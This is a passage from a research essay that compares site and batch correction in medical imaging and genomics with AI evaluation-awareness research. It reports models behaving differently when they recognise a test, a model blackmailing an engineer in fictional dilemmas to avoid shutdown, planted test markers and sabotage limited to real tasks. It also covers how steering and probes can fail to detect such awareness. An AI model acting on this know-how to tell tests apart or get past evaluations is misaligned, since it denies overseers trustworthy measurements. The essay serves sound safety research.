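The Qwen sycophancy result shows how a certificate could mislead. Between pressures of about 0.5 and 1.0, the probe performed close to chance, so the model would have received a good certificate. But it still agreed with the flat-Earther and answered the companion prompt correctly. If its answers depended on the persona, the activations that produced them must have contained information about the persona that the probe failed to find.

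An auditor could look for such signals by training new classifiers on the finished model, as Ganin and colleagues did. But these experiments use so few distinct prompts that a new classifier would almost certainly find a way to separate them. The leakage task has only eight prompts (four questions, each with and without the debug flag), and each activation contains thousands of numbers. Even a linear classifier can nearly always separate so few points in so many dimensions. A meaningful test would need many varied prompts, including some that the classifier had not seen in training.

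Domain-adversarial training would also need to cover more than the last layer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that evaluation and deployment can be distinguished at some layers, not necessarily the last, so a model whose last layer no longer shows the difference may still use it in an earlier one.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark recognized tests with a symbol. When the prompt identified it as a model with this habit, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on the exam-style benchmark MMLU and 14.8% of its answers in real conversations. Probes from the original model, before this extra training, failed to predict the symbol. Those probes had to predict the model's reaction to each prompt. An auditor who trained a probe directly on the finished model, using known test and deployment prompts, would have an easier task, but a failed probe would still be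 weak evidence that the model had not recognized a test.

A successful probe is also hard to interpret, because the three Llama results show that a failure can stop while a probe can still decode the cue. A certificate would be most useful for comparing versions of the same model, using the same probes and prompts and also measuring the model's behaviour directly.

Santos-Grueiro claims only that the training makes a cue harder to use, by making simple ways of reading it less stable, and not that it erases the information. A model could still encode the cue in a form that the probe can't read, or pass it through another part of the network. The results are consistent with the claim, but they don't measure how much harder the cue becomes to use. One possible measure is how much further training a model needs before the failure returns.

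### Hiding the context or ignoring it

Models often need the information that regime-blind training removes. A model needs the year to work out a person's age or say which tax rules apply, and it needs to tell a scientist from a beginner to choose the right level of explanation. A debug flag may give an engineer permission to see details that the model should hide from other users. The same problem would arise with real evaluation cues, because a multiple-choice question and an open conversation call for different kinds of answers.

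Santos-Grueiro accepts that the training may harm tasks that depend on deployment conditions. Imaging researchers who use ComBat partly solve this problem by listing the covariates they want to preserve. In AI, a developer would have to specify which responses to context are legitimate. It is easy to specify that a model should respond to the date of a tax return, but much harder to specify when context should make it more cautious. A model should perhaps be more careful with a live database than with a disposable copy, even though this difference would also create an evaluation-deployment gap.

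In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) hide evaluation cues without retraining the model, by removing cues from the prompt and pushing the model's activations away from the direction associated with tests. On 200 prompts that had produced strong evaluation awareness, the combination changed the models' behaviour in about 71% of cases on average, more than either step did alone. A changed response may still differ from what the model would do in deployment. The study also found that smaller models relied on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about its context. If that pattern continues, removing surface cues will become less effective as models improve.

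The essay *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that making models behave the same way when they recognize a test should take priority over keeping them from recognizing it. It notes that a model can know it is being tested and not care, and that a highly capable model will probably notice most tests anyway. Recent evidence supports the second point. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

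The essay suggests a rough way to measure the evaluation-deployment gap by comparing a model's scores on alignment tests with and without steering its activations away from test awareness. The difference would equal the gap if steering reproduced the conditions of deployment. The essay deliberately proposes no training method.

One respondent to the essay agrees that both goals are worth pursuing but is less optimistic about teaching models to ignore tests. A model with harmful long-term goals would have a reason to care about being tested, because developers might retrain it if it failed. Teaching such a model to ignore tests could require solving most of the alignment problem first. The respondent is more optimistic about making tests realistic, for example by replaying real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, but accepts that this would also fail with a sufficiently capable model.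 Such a model could wait for a public event that an evaluator could not have faked in advance.

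## Leave-site-out validation in hospitals and in AI safety testing

Researchers can directly check domain-adversarial training, or any other correction, by testing the network on data from a site that contributed nothing to building it. In leave-site-out validation, imaging researchers train a model on every site but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat until each site has been tested once. Random splitting, the more common method, divides the people at every site between the training and test data.

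### A model that has learned the hospital

Suppose four hospitals, A to D, each scan 100 people, some of whom have a disease, and each hospital's scanner gives its images a different background brightness. A model learns to identify the hospital from this brightness and gives everyone scanned there the hospital's more common diagnosis. When researchers split the scans at random into training and test sets, the model trains on scans from all four hospitals. It calls everyone at A and D ill and everyone at B and C healthy, which is correct for 80% of people. When researchers instead hold out one hospital, the model hasn't learned a diagnosis for that hospital's brightness, so it gives the one it learned for the closest brightness.

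| Hospital | Brightness | People who are ill | Closest other hospital | Diagnosis when held out | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | B | Healthy | 20% |
| B | 20 | 20% | C | Healthy | 80% |
| C | 25 | 20% | B | Healthy | 80% |
| D | 35 | 80% | C | Healthy | 20% |

Average accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. A second model uses a real sign of the disease that gives the right answer for 70% of people at every hospital, so it scores 70% under both random splitting and leave-site-out validation. Leave-site-out validation would favour this second model, the only one of the two that would be useful at a fifth hospital, whereas random splitting would favour the first.

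Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the same point about regulation: a random split can put the same artefact in both halves of the data, so a high score does not prove the competence a developer claims.

The problem is older than modern AI. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. Census workers had written the training examples, and high-school students had written the official test. Systems with less than 1% error on census workers' writing did much worse on the students'. Yann LeCun later rearranged the data into MNIST, whose training and test sets each include writers from both groups but share no individual writers. This made the two sets comparable, but a score on MNIST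 no longer shows how well a system handles writing from a new group.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known medical example is a study of chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. It used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia on new patients.

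| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the researchers mixed the NIH and Mount Sinai test images, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far above its AUC at either hospital alone. The mixing explains the difference, because AUC measures how often the network ranks an image with pneumonia above one without it. In the mixed set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. So in roughly 74% of pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and a network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospitals.

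Zech and colleagues also ranked images only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from, which scored 0.861. The published figures imply that the network correctly ranked about 98% or more of the pairs of images from different hospitals, although it correctly ranked only 73% to 81% of pairs from the same hospital.

A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Departments within one hospital can also act as separate sites. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time.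 The machines came from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

To test whether unequal disease rates caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals mixed | AUC in Indiana |
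|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the mixed test and, generally, the worse it did in Indiana. Only the balanced network did about equally well on both.

The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai also used a looser definition of pneumonia when labeling images, which may explain part of the difference between hospitals. Pooling the hospitals did no visible harm in Indiana, where the jointly trained network scored highest of the three networks, but it would have been risky to expect that network to score 0.931 there.

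### Autism classification at sites left out of training

The first release of ABIDE, the autism collection that Dinsdale and colleagues used, contains data from about 1,100 people at 20 sites, so researchers can hold out many sites in turn. In an early study cited in *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, Abraham and colleagues trained a model on 15 sites and tested it on the sixteenth. It classified 66.8% of people correctly on average.

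Much higher figures have appeared since. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) reports 95.0% accuracy, but on only 60 people, all from sites that were also in the training data. It cautions against reading this as evidence that the method works at new sites, where published accuracy has often been 60% to 70%. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) reports an average of 82.0% over 17 sites, which is at the high end of leave-site-out results.

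Differences between sites do not explain all of this variation. In *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2025) tested five types of model on the same 870 people with the same ordinary cross-validation, and all five reached about 70% accuracy. They attribute the wide range of published accuracies mainly to differences in who was included, what data researchers used and how they tested. A fair comparison of ordinary and leave-site-out validation should therefore change only how the data are split.

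In *PsyDrift*, Mohammadpour, Shaeri and Middel (2026) retrained a published network, holding out each site in turn. The network scored an AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.802 on the random split in its original report, though they warn against ranking the two figures directly because the data also differed. A logistic regression scored 0.747. Their own classifier averaged 0.798, but it ranged from 0.68 at the hardest sites to 0.94 at the easiest, so the average is a poor guide to its performance at any one new hospital.

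They then applied their system to two other collections without retraining or adjusting it. It scored 0.69 on ABIDE's second release and 0.61 on a collection for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. These scores pool everyone in a collection, so they can't be compared directly with the site average of 0.798. On the first release, one run of the classifier had a pooled score of 0.751.

Even a hidden test set can be too similar to the training data. *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which 146 people submitted programs to predict autism from brain scans. The ten best programs combined reached an AUC of about 0.80 on secret test data, but 0.72 on a European sample added after the contest. Most of the secret data came from ABIDE, the same collection as the public data. The organizers had also added a Paris hospital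 as a new site, then discovered that 56 of its patients were already in ABIDE. They removed the duplicates before their later analyses.

A poor result on a held-out site can also mislead. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) describes an attempt to use IQ to predict how much people in ABIDE moved in the scanner. The prediction appeared to work with random splits, but did worse than a simple average at every held-out site. But people moved more at some sites than at others, and a model can do poorly at a new site because it gets the average movement there wrong, even if IQ and movement are related within that site.

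### Leakage through harmonization

Researchers can spoil a held-out test by harmonizing the data before splitting it. Many studies fit ComBat to the whole dataset, so the test scans help determine the correction for the training scans. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* demonstrates this leakage in age prediction, using scans from 1,740 healthy people at 36 sites. Researchers can avoid it by estimating ComBat's settings from the training scans alone and applying them unchanged to the test scans.

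A second leak comes from the covariates. Researchers who want to predict a diagnosis often include it as a covariate so that ComBat preserves its effect. Correcting a new person's scan then requires the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict.

Suppose ComBat predicts a thickness of 2.40 mm for patients and 2.50 mm for healthy people, and one site has no shift but a scale of 2. A test scan from that site measures 2.45 mm. ComBat halves the distance between the scan and the prediction for whichever label the researcher enters, so it returns 2.425 mm for a patient label and 2.475 mm for a healthy label. The corrected scan contains a trace of the label, and a classifier can combine such traces from thousands of brain measurements. With a scale of exactly 1, both results would be 2.45 mm, so this leak depends on the scale once the settings are fixed.

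Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the effect on age prediction. In one experiment, they chose people from four datasets so that the datasets' age ranges did not overlap. In another, they used three datasets with similar ages. The table shows the average error in years.

| Harmonization | Separate age ranges | Similar ages |
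|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| Fitted to all data, age preserved | 3.82 | 6.03 |
| Fitted to training data, age preserved | 4.28 | 6.15 |
| Fitted to training data, age not preserved | 15.93 | 6.04 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 | 6.31 |

The second and third methods needed the ages of the people in the test set. The fourth did not, but when the sites' age ranges did not overlap, it removed the age signal along with the site effect, and the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. PrettYharmonize, the researchers' own method, harmonizes each test scan several times, using a different assumed age each time, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. When the sites had similar age ranges, no form of harmonization made much difference.

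A model could achieve the low errors in the middle column by recognizing which dataset a scan came from, as the pneumonia network recognized hospitals, without measuring the brain any better. Judging by the published spread of ages, guessing each dataset's average age for everyone in it would give an error of roughly 3.5 years. That is lower than the error of any method in the table, so PrettYharmonize's error of 4.12 years does not show that it would work at a new site.

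In *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* (2026), Hillman, Chen and colleagues find that current ways of combining harmonization with prediction either leak data, leave site effects in place or weaken real signals. Their alternative fills in the unknown test outcomes with statistical estimates before harmonizing.

### A site absent from the training data

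ComBat has no shift or scale to apply to a site that contributed no scans. A 2026 post on the blog Brainder provides code for fitting ComBat to training data only, and notes that this approach cannot be used when researchers hold out a whole site. They could first collect scans from the new site to estimate its correction, but then the site would not be wholly unseen.

Other methods try to predict the correction. Bayer and colleagues describe Neuroharmony, which learns from a large collection of scans how image-quality measures relate to ComBat's corrections, then estimates the correction for a single new scan from its image quality. This depends on the new scanner's faults affecting those measures in the same way as the earlier scanners' faults did.

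Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, instead correct a new site using estimates from the training sites. They estimate how age, sex, head movement and scan settings affect brain connections at each training site, then average these estimates, giving more weight to sites that agree with the others. Their full method, which has other new components, beat its competitors in leave-site-out tests on four collections. But they acknowledge that the correction leaves some bias at the new site. For example, if two known scanners read 0.02 mm and 0.04 mm too high and a third reads 0.03 mm too low, a simple average correction would subtract 0.01 mm. A new scanner that reads 0.10 mm too high would still read 0.09 mm too high after correction.

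### Holding out a family of AI tests

In AI safety testing, the nearest equivalent of a hospital is a family of tests that share a scenario, a format and often an author. A developer can train a model on one family and measure its behaviour on another. Holding out individual prompts from the same family is closer to splitting the data at random.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas that gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant refused the unethical option. They also tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations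 differ much more from the test than the first set does, because the assistant takes no action in them.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
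| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on the test dilemmas. The held-out check was an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on similar dilemmas did not improve the audit results. As in the pneumonia study, a large gain on familiar material did not carry over to unfamiliar material. Kutasov and colleagues also point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had trained on such dilemmas before its release. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very unlike the test it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

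The content of the advice mattered as well as its format. In another step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

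Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, but they do not fully understand why. In related work, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values, so similar results on the training family would not show how each behaves elsewhere.

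A held-out family also becomes less useful with repeated use. If a developer tries 50 training methods and keeps the one with the best audit score, the audit has become part of the selection. Traut and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in the autism contest, where participants could see their cross-validation scores on the public data while they worked. A developer who uses one audit to choose methods would need a second, unused family to test the final model.

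### Holding out the future

Different time periods can also be treated as different sites. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 benchmarks whose questions carry dates and cover subjects such as medical papers, patents and news. They kept each model fixed and measured how well its accuracy on earlier questions predicted its accuracy on later ones. The prediction error grew steadily with the age of the earlier questions.

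Suppose a model correctly answers 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% of the questions from four successive years, then 76% of those from the fifth. Predicting the fifth score from the average of the first four, 66%, gives an error of 10 percentage points, while using the fourth year's score gives an error of 4. In the study, using only the latest year reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. Using only the latest month reduced it by about a fifth, and forecasting methods that modelled the trend did better still. On a benchmark of recent coding problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was 12 months old instead of one.

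Two recent OpenAI models did better on newer news questions but worse on newer questions about scientific citations, so a developer cannot apply the same correction for question age to every benchmark. The study measured accuracy rather than safety, but safety tests may become outdated in a similar way, since Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates varied from week to week.

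### Every held-out test is still a test

Leave-site-out validation relies on new sites resembling the held-out ones. A held-out hospital can represent the places where doctors will use a model, but the match is imperfect. All of Zech and colleagues' Indiana images came from outpatients, for example, so they are weaker evidence about how a model would perform on hospital wards. A held-out safety test is still a test, so its results may not show how a model behaves when it isn't being tested.

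Suppose a developer holds out ten families of tests in turn, runs each one 1,000 times and finds no sabotage. If the ten are a random sample of all similar families, the developer can be 95% confident that the model would sabotage its work at a detectable rate in fewer than about 26% of all such families. Running each family more often would not lower this figure, but adding families would. Even with thousands of families, the result would apply only to tests. If the model sabotages 20% of the tasks it believes are real and none that it recognizes as tests, the results from nine families will correctly predict zero sabotage in the tenth every time.

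Kutasov and colleagues accept a version of this limit when they say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their evaluations do not cover. To learn how a model behaves in deployment, a developer needs some deployment data that has been kept out of training, such as the replayed ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues used.

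## Planted signals with a known answer

Testing on a held-out site shows how well a prediction carries over, but not whether a corrected measurement is right, because nobody knows the true thickness of a volunteer's cortex. Laboratories therefore also measure things whose properties they know in advance. AI researchers do something similar with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known property so they can check methods for detecting or removing it.

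### Phantoms and added RNA

MRI researchers use a phantom, which *A standard system phantom for magnetic resonance imaging* (2021) defines as an inanimate object used to characterize or calibrate an imaging system. They scan the phantom and compare its dimensions in the image with its known, real dimensions.

Phantoms can reveal errors that routine calibration misses. *Is Your System Calibrated?* reports MRI scans of a plastic phantom in a high-resolution scanner that had been calibrated with the manufacturer's protocol. The MRI images were squeezed along one axis and stretched along another compared with CT images of the phantom. In monthly CT scans over six months, the phantom's dimensions changed by at most 0.28%.

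Other teams use phantoms to follow scanners over time. *Assessment of MRI image distortion* covers 14 scanners over six years, using an oil-filled cylinder with control points at known positions. In *Multicenter Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy of MRI Protocols Used in Experimental Stroke*, researchers adjusted one scanner using phantom measurements, then rescanned the phantom for about six months to measure how much the readings varied. But a cylinder of oil has no cortex, so a scanner that measures it correctly can still produce brain images that put the edge of the grey matter in the wrong place.

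Gene-expression laboratories can add known amounts of synthetic RNA, called spike-ins, to each sample before processing it. A widely used set contains 92 sequences that imitate natural RNA. It comes in two mixtures, and the sequences fall into four groups whose concentrations in the first and second mixtures have ratios of 4:1, 1:1, 2:3 and 1:2. If one sample receives the first mixture and another receives the second, a good correction should recover those ratios.

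Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, give two conditions for trusting spike-ins. The biology under study must not affect the spike-ins' readings, and technical disturbances must affect them in the same way as real genes. Both conditions appeared to fail in zebrafish data. Spike-ins took up a consistently larger share of the readings in treated samples than in untreated ones. When the researchers used spike-ins to correct a comparison between two untreated samples, the correction shifted the real genes upward, although the samples did not differ in treatment.

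*cdev* (2021), which uses spike-ins to judge corrections, replies that uncorrected readings are expected to fluctuate and that this doesn't invalidate the spike-ins as a reference. This answers part of the complaint but doesn't explain why spike-ins and real genes behaved differently in the two untreated samples.

Another option is to process the same reference sample in every batch. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* (2023) describes working on a logarithmic scale and, for each gene, subtracting the average of three reference measurements from the value in every other sample in the batch.

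### Control genes and unrecorded batches

Researchers can also use genes already in the sample, if they have good reason to think the condition under study does not affect those genes. Johann Gagnon-Bartsch and Terence Speed based a method called "remove unwanted variation", or RUV, on such control genes. Unlike with ComBat, researchers can use RUV without knowing which batch each sample came from.

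Suppose a laboratory measures six samples in two batches but keeps no record of the batches. The disease does not affect the control gene.

| Sample | Diagnosis | Control gene | Gene of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | Ill | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | Ill | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | Healthy | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | Healthy | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | Healthy | 12 | 6 |

The control gene separates samples 1, 2 and 4 from samples 3, 5 and 6, and the disease can't be the reason. Within each group, the gene of interest reads 3 units higher in ill people. Ignoring the batches would give a difference of 2.67. Subtracting the control gene's shift of 2 units from samples 3, 5 and 6 would overcorrect and give 3.33, because the batch raised the gene of interest by only 1 unit.

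RUV avoids the second mistake by using control genes to find the hidden batches and then estimating their effect on each gene separately. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data*, write the model as

Y = Xβ + Wα + ε,

where Y holds the readings, X the factor of interest (here, diagnosis) and W the hidden disturbances. β and α are the effects of X and W on each gene, and ε is noise. For control genes β is zero, so any strong pattern they share across samples must come from W. The method extracts the strongest patterns and includes them in a regression for every gene.

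Risso and colleagues got reasonable results from RUV even with the zebrafish spike-ins, because RUV re-estimates α for each gene. It did better with a larger set of control genes, since only 59 of the 92 spike-ins were present in enough samples to use. *Large-scale analysis of temporal gene expression variation in peripheral blood* (2026) used genes that are active at similar levels in all samples to extract 12 hidden factors from 970 blood samples. Two of the factors accounted for most of the technical variation between batches.

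A badly chosen control can be worse than no control. Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 samples with 10,000 genes each, including 100 true controls, for the harder case where the analyst does not know the factor of interest either. The table shows the error left after correction.

| Correction | Disturbance unrelated to the factor of interest | Disturbance identical to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
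| ComBat | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| RUV, true control genes | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| RUV, other genes used as controls | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| RUV with partial removal | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Repeated samples | 0.32 | 0.30 |

RUV beat ComBat in the first column partly because ComBat can handle only labelled batches and the simulation also included a continuous disturbance, such as RNA quality. In the second column, ComBat and ordinary RUV removed the factor of interest along with the disturbance. Partial removal shrinks the estimated disturbance before subtracting it. In the last method, the same sample is measured twice under different conditions, much as a travelling subject is scanned on two scanners.

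Analysts rarely know for certain that a gene is a true control. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* (2022) treats a set of control genes as good enough if using it improves the corrected data on several measures. This is workable, but the controls no longer provide an independent check on the correction.

### A model that adds type hints during tests

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) planted a known signal in a language model. They trained the model to write type hints in its Python code when it believes it is being evaluated, and to leave them out in deployment. A type hint is an optional note stating what kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Type hints normally don't affect how the program runs, so they are a harmless sign of what the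 model believes, and researchers can easily count them.

Donnelly and colleagues note that this model treats any interaction with a particular fictional company as an evaluation. A researcher can therefore mention the company and check whether a correction removes the type hints.

The correction was activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations. Hua and colleagues built their direction much as Nguyen and colleagues did for their probe, but pointed it towards deployment. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are currently being deployed:" and "You are currently being tested:", and read the activations at each prompt's last token. While the model answers a new prompt, steering replaces its activation a with a + s × d, where d is the direction and s is the strength.

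If each activation had only two numbers, d might be (−0.6, 0.8). Steering the activation (4, 3) with a strength of 2 gives (2.8, 4.6). Its score along d rises from 0 to 2, and the component at right angles to d stays the same.

Hua and colleagues calculated the direction from the model before its special training. After that training, a prompt that mentions a test would also prepare the model to write type hints, so a direction calculated from the trained model could contain the planted habit as well as the belief. Steering might then suppress the habit without changing the belief. Using the earlier model is also more realistic, because a developer looking for unknown misbehaviour would not have examples of it. Steering towards deployment with the earlier model's direction did reduce the type hints, which suggests that the trained model still used much of its earlier representation of being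 tested.

But training can change that representation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* repeated the calculation at several stages of training for two open models. The direction from the raw text predictor had a cosine similarity with those from later stages of only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, where 1 means identical. At 0.72, a step of length 1 along the old direction moves the activation 0.72 along the new one and about 0.69 at right angles to it. Among the later stages the similarity was at least 0.998, so a direction taken after the first round of instruction training may remain usable for longer.

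### A marker for any subject

Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, published in November 2026, uses a section sign (§), which can appear in an answer on any subject, whereas type hints can appear only in code. Their training documents describe a fictional family of models, the X100, that add the sign when they recognize a test. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the sign from the model organism's written reasoning, so that a detector could not succeed just by reading that reasoning.

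At least 86% of 714 sampled reasoning traces from answers with the sign did not mention a test. The organism marked 72.4% of its answers to prompts that the original model had described as looking like test questions, compared with 16.5% for other prompts. But it marked only 10.6% of its answers to prompts where the original model had suspected that the user was trying to test it, compared with 23.7% for the rest.

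The marker therefore works across subjects but mainly detects one kind of cue. It appeared in 99.9% of answers to the multiple-choice benchmark TruthfulQA and 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. On AgentHarm, where the model uses tools to carry out harmful tasks, the marker never appeared. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised that rate to only 6.3%.

### Steering compared with telling the model

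Donnelly and colleagues steered the new organism with Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs and compared this with adding a sentence to the prompt. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

| Prompts | No statement | "Currently deployed" | "Not currently being evaluated" | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
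| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

In all 14 sets of prompts tested, steering reduced the marker more than telling the model that it was deployed. Telling it that it was not being evaluated usually worked best. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the two statements had different effects because a deployed model can still be evaluated. The second statement also directly contradicts the condition in the rule the organism had learned. The organism may have applied the rule to that sentence without changing its view of the exam question. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether a model with real suspicions would believe its developer.

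Stronger steering made the marker appear less often but eventually reduced the model's accuracy. On a set of 500 reasoning questions, the marker appeared 98.1% of the time without steering. Adding a vector 12% as long as a typical activation at each of six layers lowered this to 46.6% and barely changed accuracy. At 14%, the rate fell to 29.6%, but accuracy dropped by 7.4 percentage points.

Steering resembles ComBat's additive shift, since both add a fixed amount to each number in a list. ComBat estimates the amount from data collected at both sites, but a developer has no deployment data before release. Steering needs only pairs of sentences, which give the direction of the shift but not the correct strength. Researchers can use the planted marker to help choose a strength, since they know the marker should disappear in deployment. They can't use it to determine what strength would make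 the model deceive or sabotage as much as it would in deployment.

ComBat's shift also changes every reading from a site by the same amount, whereas steering changes an activation that later layers then process. Suppose the model adds the sign whenever its score for "being tested" exceeds 1, and steering lowers every score by 2. A prompt that scored 2 loses the sign, but one that scored 5 keeps it. This could explain why the same vector nearly eliminated the sign on WildChat but left it on 90.6% of MMLU answers.

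### Detectors that missed the marker

The marker also lets researchers check detectors of unspoken evaluation awareness against a known answer. Donnelly and colleagues built their detectors on the original model, so the detectors had no information about the marker's new meaning. They tested linear probes, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, and they based its score on words about testing and deployment. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into it.

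The table gives AUCs for predicting the sign just before the model starts to reason, when the detectors generally did best. EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain harmful requests with added hints that the model is being tested.

| Detector | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from the 16 pairs | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best trained probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
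| Best Jacobian lens score | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best activation oracle score | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

No method did clearly better than chance on Triggers. The high scores on BBH are not good evidence either, because its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Like the earlier probes whose results depended on wording, a detector could score well on BBH without detecting any belief about being tested.

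Choosing the best of many scores also raises the medians. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes at 11 positions, and the best reached 0.661 at the position shown. They also tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. These averaged 0.523 at the same position, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, so an unrelated direction could match the best probe by chance.

The direction from the 16 pairs was the most effective one for steering, but it was useless for detection on three of the four sets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* similarly found that pushing activations towards evaluation made models talk more about being tested, by up to about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but that a prompt's score along the same direction barely predicted whether they would. One possible reason is that topic and format also affect a prompt's score and can hide the part that reflects evaluation.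 Steering adds to the score directly, whatever the topic.

Some of the detectors' apparent errors may come from wrong labels. EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain many prompts where the original model was suspicious of the user's intentions, and the organism tends to omit the sign for this kind of awareness. If a detector correctly found such a suspicion but the organism had omitted the sign, the test would count the detection as a false alarm.

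### Planted and natural behaviour

A behaviour that researchers plant may be simpler than one that develops in ordinary training, or the network may store it differently. Donnelly and colleagues' model learned an explicit rule from 164,470 documents and was supposed to produce the same symbol whenever it recognized a test. A model that learned to behave well during tests because training rewarded it might have no such rule, and its reaction could vary from task to task. The special training also had side effects, such as reducing the typical length of an answer to an MMLU question, including the reasoning, from 875 tokens to 368.

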